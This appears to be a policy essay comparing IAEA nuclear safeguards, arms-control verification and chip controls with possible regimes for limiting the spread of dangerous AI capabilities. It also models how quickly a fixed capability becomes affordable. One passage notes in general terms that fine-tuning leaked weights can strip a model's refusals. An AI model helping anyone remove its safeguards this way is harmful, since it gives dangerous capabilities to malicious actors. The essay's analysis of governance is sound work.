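# AI non-proliferation with less intrusion than nuclear safeguards

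## Nuclear safeguards and the AI inputs that could be controlled

Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from actors who do not yet have it. The best-known case is nuclear weapons. Under a treaty in force since 1970, most states have promised not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that these states' civilian reactors, fuel plants and laboratories do not supply a weapons program. The declarations, measurements and inspections it uses are called safeguards.

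Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar worry. An AI model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be far more dangerous if ten thousand people had it than if three did. Krawec (2026) observes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that policymakers, company leaders and technologists have discussed an "IAEA for AI" at length, and that critics have often dismissed the analogy as unworkable.

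Any such regime would face three conflicting demands. It would have to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and to do so for decades, because a fixed capability, such as useful help with a pathogen, stays equally dangerous after the most advanced models have moved far beyond it. It should also intrude less than the IAEA does, by requiring those under it to disclose less information, allow less physical access and give up less freedom to act. Inspecting every computer on Earth might satisfy the first two demands but would plainly fail the third, while relying on unchecked promises would avoid intrusion but probably wouldn't stop anyone.

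### The treaty bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five members that qualify are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states get them. All the other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

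In return, the non-nuclear states keep their right to civilian nuclear energy, with a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. Every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, also commits to negotiating in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty bars members from supplying nuclear material, or the specialized equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply to the material. A government that wants to buy a reactor abroad therefore has a practical reason to let inspectors in.

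### How safeguards work

The process starts when the state declares all its nuclear material and describes each facility's layout, where material enters and leaves, and how the operator measures it. Under the current rule, the state must provide this description for a new plant as soon as the government decides to build it. The IAEA uses the design to divide the plant into areas, each with its own material accounts, and to choose where to measure.

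Then comes accounting, which works much as it does in a warehouse. For each area and period:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its records should show 520 kg. If the operator measures everything on the premises and finds 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. This does not necessarily mean theft, since no scale is perfect and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain, and that error is large in a big plant. A facility that handled 8,000 kg a year and measured to within 1 percent would have an uncertainty of 80 kg.

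According to IAEA training slides, accounting is the basic method, and seals and cameras are important complements to it. They preserve what inspectors learned on the last visit. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, gives the examples of video cameras over spent fuel pools and seals on reactor components. Inspectors must measure again if a seal is broken, although a broken seal proves nothing by itself.

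During an inspection, IAEA staff compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, take measurements and collect samples. They also look for tricks listed in the IAEA's glossary, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another site for the visit. Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state, which the IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes as the final product of the process. The agency aims for credible assurance and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

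How intensively inspectors check nuclear material depends on how much there is and how quickly it could be made into a weapon. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. Allowing for manufacturing losses, it is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 percent of that isotope. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. Timely detection means noticing a diversion before the material could be converted, so material that can be converted fastest needs the most frequent checks.

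The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, a figure often mistaken for the least a bomb requires. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower figure. The extra inspections would be very expensive for a chronically underfunded agency, so the choice of 8 kg is partly a decision about money.

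### What the first system missed

Until 1991 inspectors mostly checked what states had declared, facility by facility. Safeguards agreements arguably gave them authority to look further, but they seldom used it. Iraq, a member of the NPT since 1969, had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at its nuclear research center. According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. The rest of Iraq's nuclear work came to light only after the Gulf War. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the reforms that followed, reports that some of this work had gone on in buildings next door to the ones under inspection.

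The most important reform was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. It is meant to help inspectors check that a state's declaration is complete, as well as correct about the material it lists. A state that adopts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, starting with uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to places outside the declared facilities. If the IAEA then finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use.

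States choose whether to sign safeguards agreements, and by mid-2025 the IAEA (2025) counted 191 with agreements in force, 144 of them with Additional Protocols. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that for 2025 the IAEA reached the "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that it found all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It had not finished evaluating another 63. Establishing that a country is hiding nothing takes years, even when the country cooperates.

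The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each has voluntarily offered to accept some, partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The state lists eligible civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect. The state may also withdraw material from safeguards. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, reports the IAEA's conclusion for that year that material at the selected facilities in the five states had stayed in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow. The exemption complicates applying the nuclear model to AI, because the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, are both among the five and have never been subject to comprehensive safeguards.

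Safeguards also depend on continuing consent. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged facilities since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran had not said what became of its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA (2026) had warned Tehran in January that without declarations and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Inspectors could not force their way in, but the IAEA could publicly raise the alarm about the unaccounted-for uranium because it had verified the stock earlier.

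### How an AI model is made, and how it spreads

The AI models at issue are large neural networks. Each consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer sets the weights by training the model on specialized chips with an enormous amount of data, mostly text and computer code. At each step, the model predicts the next fragment of text, or token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode the model's capabilities.

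Training an AI model takes far more computation than producing a single answer with it. A standard approximation counts six operations per weight per token of training text, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per weight per token, or some 2 × 10¹⁴ for a thousand-token answer, which is thirty billion times less. At two bytes each, the weights take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

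People who want to control AI have therefore focused mostly on compute, meaning this calculation and the chips that supply it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that regulators can know the amount of compute before a model is trained, but often learn what the model can do only afterward, when someone may already have stolen it. Chips also come from very few firms. By Belfield's count, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each kind of dual-use equipment on the nuclear export lists has between 6 and 59 worldwide. Belfield would copy the NPT's commercial incentive directly, offering access to advanced chips in return for accepting oversight. The proposal assumes that frontier models, the most capable in existence, will keep needing huge concentrations of chips, and Belfield acknowledges that better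 algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

People can acquire a capability without repeating the original training run. A thief who copies the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. A developer may also make an open release, publishing the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. This can add a skill or stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. A rival without the weights can use distillation, which means putting many questions to the model through its ordinary paid service and training a second model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it may be good enough for the rival's purpose.

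### Uranium, chips and copies

The accounting equation works for plutonium, and would work for chips, because a physical object cannot be in two places at once. It fails for model weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the closing stock still matches the records.

| Input | What an inspector could count | What use does to it | What a theft leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
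| Plutonium, enriched uranium | Kilograms | Reactors consume or transform it | A shortfall |
| AI chips | Chips | Slow wear over years | An empty rack |
| Weights | Nothing fixed; copies are free | Nothing | The original, intact |
| Training methods | Nothing | Nothing, and use tends to spread them | The original, intact |

It also helps inspectors that usable uranium is scarce and that hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs it. Chips are physical too, but they are used throughout the economy, and one data center may serve a bank, a weather service and an AI developer on the same day. The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material once a reactor has consumed it or someone has diluted it until it is no longer usable, but model weights on the open internet never reach an equivalent point.

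The significant quantity has no stable counterpart in AI either. The values for uranium date from the IAEA's first glossary, in 1980, and still hold because the physics of a chain reaction has not changed. The AI equivalent would be the compute needed to reproduce some fixed capability, and that amount falls from year to year. Timely detection would also be harder. Even the fastest nuclear path leaves inspectors about a week, whereas someone with stolen weights and a rack of suitable chips could use the model the same day.

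Still, the nuclear regime has always relied less on secrecy than on control of plutonium and enriched uranium. The physics of the bomb has long been in textbooks, but it is of little use without those materials. Chips could likewise be the scarce input without which knowledge of AI is harmless, but only as long as a dangerous capability requires more chips than an unsupervised buyer can get.

### Which IAEA tools carry over

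Krawec's study goes through the IAEA's tools one by one and leaves aside whether the world should have an IAEA for AI. It covers 24 tools, which draw on what states report, what inspectors collect, and other sources such as news and trade data. For each tool, Krawec looks for a counterpart in model development and in compute, then asks how technically hard it would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three examples in full, one rated high for feasibility, one medium and one low.

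The Open Source Information System gets the high rating. It is a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility for analysts to check. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. Voluntary reporting gets the medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, and AI developers similarly publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers could add incident reports and test results, though each firm would still decide what to leave out.

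The physical inventory listing, the itemized count of material that the accounting equation starts from, has the low rating. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, including memory and cooling systems. Krawec finds the idea sound, but no international body has the power to demand such a list.

In these three cases, the easier a tool is to set up, the less it can prove. A public database will miss a training run that a company or ministry keeps secret. At the IAEA, the database supplements the other two streams, and Krawec credits the agency's success to checking each stream against the others. An AI database on its own would have no declarations to test. The hardware list would supply them, but it would require a new authority and a good deal of disclosure. It would also count only chips, so a data center could file an accurate inventory even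 if a copy of its best model had left the building.

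## What counts as invasive, and how invasive nuclear safeguards are

A camera over a spent fuel pool and a complete hardware list for a data center both intrude, but in different ways. To say which of two controls is more invasive, it helps to ask the same six questions about each:

- Whom does it cover: governments, companies or private individuals?
- What must they disclose, and who gets to see it?
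- Which places can the checker enter?
- How continuously does the checker watch?
- Can the checker forbid an activity, or only report on it?
- How many people does it affect?

A measure can reduce people's control over what they do without reducing their privacy, or the reverse. A government can ban chip exports to another country without learning anything about the buyers there or sending anyone into their buildings, but the buyers lose the use of the chips. A camera at a reactor records everything that passes in front of it but doesn't prevent any activity. A company with trade secrets might well prefer the ban, while a hospital that needs the chips would prefer the camera.

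### How the IAEA scores

Safeguards cover almost every country, 192 by one count (Madden 2026, *Viewpoint*), but the burden falls unevenly. The IAEA has less responsibility in the nuclear-weapon states, where much of the current reactor construction is under way (Findlay, *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”*). Within a country, plant operators do most of the work of keeping records and hosting inspectors, and private individuals are hardly involved.

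Nuclear safeguards require states to disclose detailed information, but only about their nuclear industry. A state that has adopted the Additional Protocol reports its general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, in addition to plant layouts and material accounts. The IAEA keeps this information confidential from rival governments and the public, which makes disclosure much easier for states to accept.

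IAEA inspectors make many visits in total but enter any one site fairly rarely. In 2023 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, which took over 14,000 calendar days of inspectors' time, according to NEI Magazine. That averages about 11 days per location per year, or about 38 inspectors in the field worldwide on a given day. The time varies widely between sites. At Rokkasho in Japan, the site of a large plant for separating plutonium, the IAEA jointly runs a laboratory on the premises, whereas an inspector may visit a small research reactor once a year.

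The IAEA uses equipment such as cameras and seals to monitor nuclear sites between inspectors' visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists the agency's 2025 totals: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 seals checked, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

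Nuclear safeguards cost less than one might expect. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, which is 39 percent of the agency's operating budget and roughly €130,000 for each location. The budget limits how much the agency can intrude, and member states refused even to adjust it for inflation.

The IAEA scores very low on control. It cannot order a state to stop enriching uranium or to close a plant. The NPT contains the ban on nuclear weapons, and supplier governments decide whether to sell equipment. The IAEA reports what it finds, and its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council.

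The agency also varies its effort from state to state. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts work out each route by which a state could obtain weapons material and sort the routes by how long they would take: two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. Shorter routes get more checks, as does material that can be converted quickly. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all with Additional Protocols and a clean "broader conclusion". For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

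Remote monitoring reduces visits further. The IAEA now routinely receives data remotely from reactors in the United Arab Emirates, and at seven Canadian facilities software sorts through the surveillance images, which saves inspectors a good deal of time. Plants can make room for such equipment from the start, and Madden describes how considering safeguards during design reduces the burden on the operator and the risk of expensive alterations later. But replacing visits with cameras means more continuous watching, so the operator exchanges one kind of intrusion for another.

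Remote monitoring also cannot fully replace access to a site. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, satellite images still showed activity at the enrichment sites in Natanz and Fordow. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* reports that the IAEA could not confirm the purpose of this activity without entering the sites.

### Short notice, shrouds and exemptions

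A visit exposes more when the host has less time to prepare and may cover up less. For a routine inspection of a declared plant, a standard safeguards agreement requires a week's notice, or 24 hours if the plant holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. The agency may also make some routine inspections unannounced. State officials may accompany the inspectors, and the state can refuse a particular inspector.

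The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice for complementary access, the wider access that the Additional Protocol allows. If inspectors are already at a site and want to see another building there, the minimum is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. A site could put away documents in two hours but could not dismantle an enrichment hall. The protocol bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and away from declared nuclear sites inspectors mostly need a specific question or inconsistency to resolve.

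A state can also ask for managed access, which lets it shield secrets during a visit. The protocol allows this on three grounds: to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security rules, and to protect commercially sensitive information. At an enrichment plant, for example, an operator might cover the centrifuges but let inspectors swab the surfaces around them for particles of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors can then learn whether the plant has exceeded its declared enrichment level without learning how to build a centrifuge. If the restrictions would stop the IAEA from reaching a credible answer, the host has to offer another way to answer the question.

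Managed access works well for uranium because the evidence inspectors need is physically separate from the secrets being protected. Inspectors can learn the enrichment level from dust on a wall without learning anything about the enrichment machine's design. It is much less clear whether an AI data center has evidence that is separate from its secrets. A set of techniques called structured transparency tries to create that separation by letting inspectors learn one agreed fact and nothing else.

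More than half of the states under safeguards have a much lighter arrangement called a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures for a state with little or no nuclear material. By the IAEA's count, 99 states had one in operation in mid-2025. Of these, 86 used the text the agency's board revised in 2005, and 13 still used the original from 1974.

Under the original text of the protocol, a state doesn't have to submit even an initial report on its nuclear material, and the IAEA has no right to verify anything there while the protocol is in force. The board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for states that keep the original text, of which there were 15 in 2024. The revised text restores the initial report and the right to inspect, though inspectors seldom have reason to use it. A light regime can skip visits to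 a country that has nothing to divert at little risk, but if it also gives up the right to visit, nobody can tell when the country's situation has changed.

### Missile plants, chemical works and test sites

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often treat as one. The IAEA works inside states to verify that their civilian nuclear programs really are civilian. In arms control verification, states check that the other side is keeping to agreed limits on its weapons. Arms control verification has ranged from the "extremely intrusive" to the "entirely remote".

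The most intrusive inspections were those under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to make sure none carried a banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By comparison, the IAEA has about 38 inspectors in the field worldwide.

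Yet the inspectors at Votkinsk watched the exits and had no general right to walk around the factory. The plant went on making another missile that the treaty allowed, and the inspectors could not see its production lines. The monitoring was continuous but disclosed fairly little, and it worked because a missile some 16 meters long could not leave except through the exits they watched.

Chemical inspection is closer to the IAEA's model. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons outright, but many of their ingredients also go into ordinary products, so its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as weapons stockpiles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about a hundred inspectors. Any member state may also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state may manage access but has no right to refuse. On paper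 this goes further than anything the IAEA can do, but no government used it in the convention's first quarter century.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has a network of 337 facilities that detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces. Tremors from a nuclear explosion travel thousands of kilometers, so the sensors can detect one without anybody visiting the test site. The treaty would also permit on-site inspections after a suspicious event, but it has never come into force, which is partly why the regime is entirely remote.

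| Regime | Whom it covers | What the checker learns | Entry | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Civilian nuclear industry in most countries | Material accounts, plant layouts, fuel-cycle plans | About 3,000 activities a year | Cameras and seals, with periodic visits |
| INF at the factory gate | One missile plant in each country | What leaves the plant | Exits and perimeter | Around the clock for 13 years |
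| Chemical weapons | Weapons stocks and commercial chemical plants | Chemicals held, made and used | Routine visits, plus an unused right to go anywhere | Mostly periodic |
| Test ban | Any place where a test might occur | Tremors, sounds, radioactive traces | None so far | Constant |

None of these inspectors could forbid anything. In every case the governments wrote the ban into a treaty and left the inspectors to report.

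Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to see which kinds of treaty use which kinds of checking. It holds 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The researchers sorted the inspectors into three groups: those the parties send to each other, those who work for a body the treaty creates, and those borrowed from an existing organization.

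In treaties between two states, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95 percent of the time. In treaties among many states, an institution supplied the inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-state treaties. Part of the reason is that two states need only two inspection teams, while a hundred states all inspecting one another would create 9,900 pairings of inspector and inspected. Findings from a neutral staff are also harder to dismiss as political.

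Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. The database also has ten clauses in which states promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence) and seven that ban concealment from them. All seventeen are in two-party treaties.

On this basis, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring of electricity data, chip export records and patterns of cloud use. It would also visit top-tier sites. Any anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful neighbor.

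The database supports part of this. It shows what negotiators chose, which is good evidence of what they found acceptable, but it doesn't measure whether the mechanisms caught anyone. The 99 mechanisms aren't independent cases, since they average three per treaty and several of the treaties come from the same American-Soviet relationship. Remote monitoring also isn't necessarily less invasive, since patterns of cloud use can reveal what thousands of unrelated customers are doing, while a camera above a fuel pool records fuel.

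### When inspection helps an attacker

Even states that intend to keep their word have a further reason to resist inspectors. Inspection good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to win a war against them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this risk to explain why rivals seldom agree to unrestricted access, which would remove the fear of cheating. Without a deal, both pay for weapons that largely cancel out, so both would be better off if they agreed to stop arming.

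In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can deter cheating if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, and S is what the deal saves the two sides, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is getting the weapon than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected net gain from cheating.

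With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the expected profit is 4, and monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts to outweigh it. This minimum detection rate is the transparency requirement. If the weapon is twice as valuable (G = 100), the requirement rises to about 89 percent.

There is also a limit to how intrusive inspections can be before a deal fails. As the watched state opens up, the watcher learns more about its defenses, until it gains more from attacking, or from arming against the weaknesses it has found, than from honoring the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. Suppose the watcher reaches it once inspections are thorough enough to catch half of all attempts. Any detection rate between a third and a half then supports a deal on the less valuable weapon, but no rate supports one on the more valuable weapon, even though both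 sides want a deal.

An ammunition store passes this test fairly easily. Suppose a treaty allows 500 shells and inspectors count 400. The shells work just as well after the count. The visit does reveal where the store is and how thick its doors are, which would be useful to a bomber crew, but the host can reduce that exposure by moving the shells to a yard for counting.

Inspecting a cyber arsenal would compromise the weapons and still prove very little. Suppose a state declares 40 exploits, each a program that breaks into a rival's systems through a flaw the rival hasn't noticed. To confirm that all 40 are real, an inspector must see how they work, and a rival who learns this can repair the flaws, making the exploits useless. Even then, the state could have a second set on a drive in another building. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons,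 since ships are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels.

AI has elements of both. Chips are like the shells, because counting them doesn't make them less useful. Weights and training methods are closer to the exploits, because an inspector who can read them can copy them. A copied model still works for its owner, though, who loses exclusivity and perhaps a commercial lead.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when a capability is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or hard to distinguish from civilian activity, because inspectors then have to look harder to be equally sure. It is also worse when unrelated secrets are kept in the same place. By this reasoning, a commercial data center in an open country should be tolerable to inspect, but a military one that also handles intelligence might be impossible to inspect.

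Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Outsiders read the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and Coe and Vaynman count the resulting uncertainty among the causes of the 2003 war.

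The case also suggests that who receives the information matters a great deal. In the basic model, the watcher is the potential attacker. If the watcher were instead an international staff that kept secrets, the host could reveal more before its rival gained an advantage. But Iraq's inspectors worked under the UN, and Iraq still didn't trust them to keep its secrets from Washington.

### Five hundred data centers or a hundred million computers

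The six questions can give very different answers about how invasive a policy is. Suppose one policy puts 500 large data centers under close watch, with cameras, complete chip inventories and resident inspectors. Another installs a small program on 100 million ordinary computers. The program checks once a day whether the computer is running a prohibited AI model and reports only yes or no.

The close watch burdens each party far more than the scan does. It exposes trade secrets and puts strangers in the building every day, while the scan reveals only the answer to one yes-or-no question, which for nearly everyone is no. But if each data center has 200 staff, the close watch affects about 100,000 people, all of them at work, and their employers have lawyers and can bargain over terms. The scan affects a thousand times as many people, mostly at home, and nobody can negotiate with each of them.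 The total burdens would be equal if the burden on one data center equaled the combined burden on 200,000 computer owners, but there is no agreed way to decide whether it does.

The scan would also have to become more intrusive to be effective. Suppose that it wrongly flags one computer in a thousand over a year, and that 50 people really are running the prohibited model. Investigators then face about 100,000 innocent owners along with the 50, and can tell them apart only by inspecting their machines much more closely. If the close watch wrongly flags one data center in a hundred, it produces five false alarms, which inspectors already on the premises can resolve. People running the prohibited model would also delete the scanning program. To prevent that, the authorities would have to stop owners from changing the software on their own computers, so owners would lose much of their control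 over their machines as well as a little privacy.

A state with military secrets in its data centers might still prefer the scan, because it could find exposing its citizens easier than exposing those secrets.

The two policies also have different purposes. Only watching data centers could reveal a large training run, and only the scan might find a stolen model running in someone's spare room. Comparing how intrusive they are makes little sense until they share a purpose, because any policy can be made less intrusive by having it achieve less.

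A fair comparison therefore starts with effectiveness, which depends on the capability a control is meant to contain, whom it must keep from getting that capability, and for how long. Among controls that are about equally effective, one is less intrusive if it is lighter on at least one of the six dimensions and no heavier on the others. Some controls are lighter on some dimensions and heavier on others, as remote cameras are when they replace visits. A single total score would hide this trade-off from the people affected, who need to know what they are giving up and what they get in return. The period matters as much as the purpose, because two controls that are equally effective this year may differ greatly in ten years if one of them has to reach more and more people to keep the same capability contained.

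## Why control of a fixed AI capability gets harder each year

Policies to limit AI can target either the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever the most capable models can do at the time. A government targets it when it wants to know who is training the world's largest model this year, or to stop a rival from training it. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as enough skill in virology to guide a novice through making smallpox.

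In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguished between training the best model in the world, which gets more expensive every year, and matching an older model, which gets cheaper. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the AI developer Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Very few companies can keep up with that spending, so a regime that watches only the frontier has few parties to watch.

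The value of a control also depends on whether it is meant to delay access or deny it permanently. A three-year delay is very valuable if someone uses the time to develop a vaccine or repair vulnerable software, but much less so if the aim was to keep terrorists from ever having the capability.

### A bomb that needs less uranium each year

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, lock down weights and build protections against misuse into the models. Toner agrees that the danger is real. Her case against permanent denial runs roughly like this:

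1. Some capabilities stay dangerous however far the frontier moves.
2. Once someone has achieved a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly.
3. As the cost falls, more people can afford it, and eventually some of them will want to do harm.
4. So a regime that tries to deny the capability for good must watch more and more people, or fail.

Toner contrasts this with the nuclear case by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon, and the enrichment level required, keep falling. At first, governments could guard just the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to scrutinize anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

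An invented example shows how fast that could happen. Suppose the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 shrank by a factor of six every year. A bomb would need about 700 grams after two years, 19 grams after four, and half a gram after six, which is about as much as a 25-tonne truckload of ordinary soil contains. Inspections that began at a few enrichment plants would have spread to people's gardens, and inspectors would have been less and less likely to find anything.

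Toner favors limited, targeted efforts to postpone wide availability, and considers the current lag between private models and their openly available equivalents valuable. She also reports that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. Her argument doesn't apply to controls aimed at the frontier. Export controls might well limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, even though they can't stop someone from stacking eight in a basement.

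### How long until an individual can afford it

Suppose that reproducing a capability costs C₀ today and that the cost falls by a factor of k each year. After t years it costs:

C(t) = C₀ / kᵗ

Someone with a budget of B can afford it once the cost has dropped to B, which takes:

t = ln(C₀/B) / ln k

The cost of a $100 million capability has to fall by a factor of 10,000 before a person with $10,000 can afford it. This takes about 8.4 years if the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year (k = 3), and about 5.1 years if it falls by a factor of 6 (k = 6).

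A higher starting cost adds relatively little delay. If the capability cost $1 billion instead, the person would have to wait only another 2.1 years at k = 3, or 1.3 years at k = 6. The same arithmetic applies to any control that works by making chips more expensive. Doubling a buyer's costs adds about seven and a half months at k = 3 and less than five at k = 6. Slowing the fall in cost has a larger effect, since reducing k from 6 to 3 adds more than three years.

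The model leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts, all of which would lengthen the wait. It also assumes the person has to train an AI model from scratch, which nobody needs to do once the weights are public.

### Current estimates of the fall

The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance falls as chips improve, so that a dollar buys more computation, and as better methods get more out of each operation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) combines the two effects into what it calls compute efficiency. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of at least 3.8 a year. The computing to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed the same performance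 for a tenth of the price, which implies a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

For recent language models, the most careful estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Then they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by one method at several sizes, to see how much capability extra compute buys. The average was 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Models at the frontier had meanwhile been gaining 0.297 points a year that extra compute didn't account for. The yearly saving follows from the two numbers:

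e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year. The uncertainty ranges from no fall to a factor of 50, because estimates of how much compute improves capability differ across the three families. Among the models that used compute most efficiently, the central estimate was a factor of 9. That is probably closer to the rate for a developer trying to match an existing capability with as little compute as possible. It may still be too low, since Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, and distillation is an obvious way to catch up with less compute.

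Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a range of 16× to 60× per year for models released from 2023 to 2025, compared with an earlier standard estimate of about 3× per year for 2012 to 2023. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with far less.

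The objection seems right about steady progress, but it doesn't help a regulator much. If the first developer of a dangerous capability overspends, the cost of reproducing it will still fall sharply over the next year or two. But a follower can eliminate that waste only once, so it would be a mistake to assume that the cost will fall 60-fold every year for five years.

There is also good reason to think that the fall slows as the models get smaller. Around 2017, developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage grows with the scale of training. Reproducing a fixed capability takes a smaller scale of training each year, and such improvements help less at smaller scales. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this, so they assumed that gains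 are equal at every scale.

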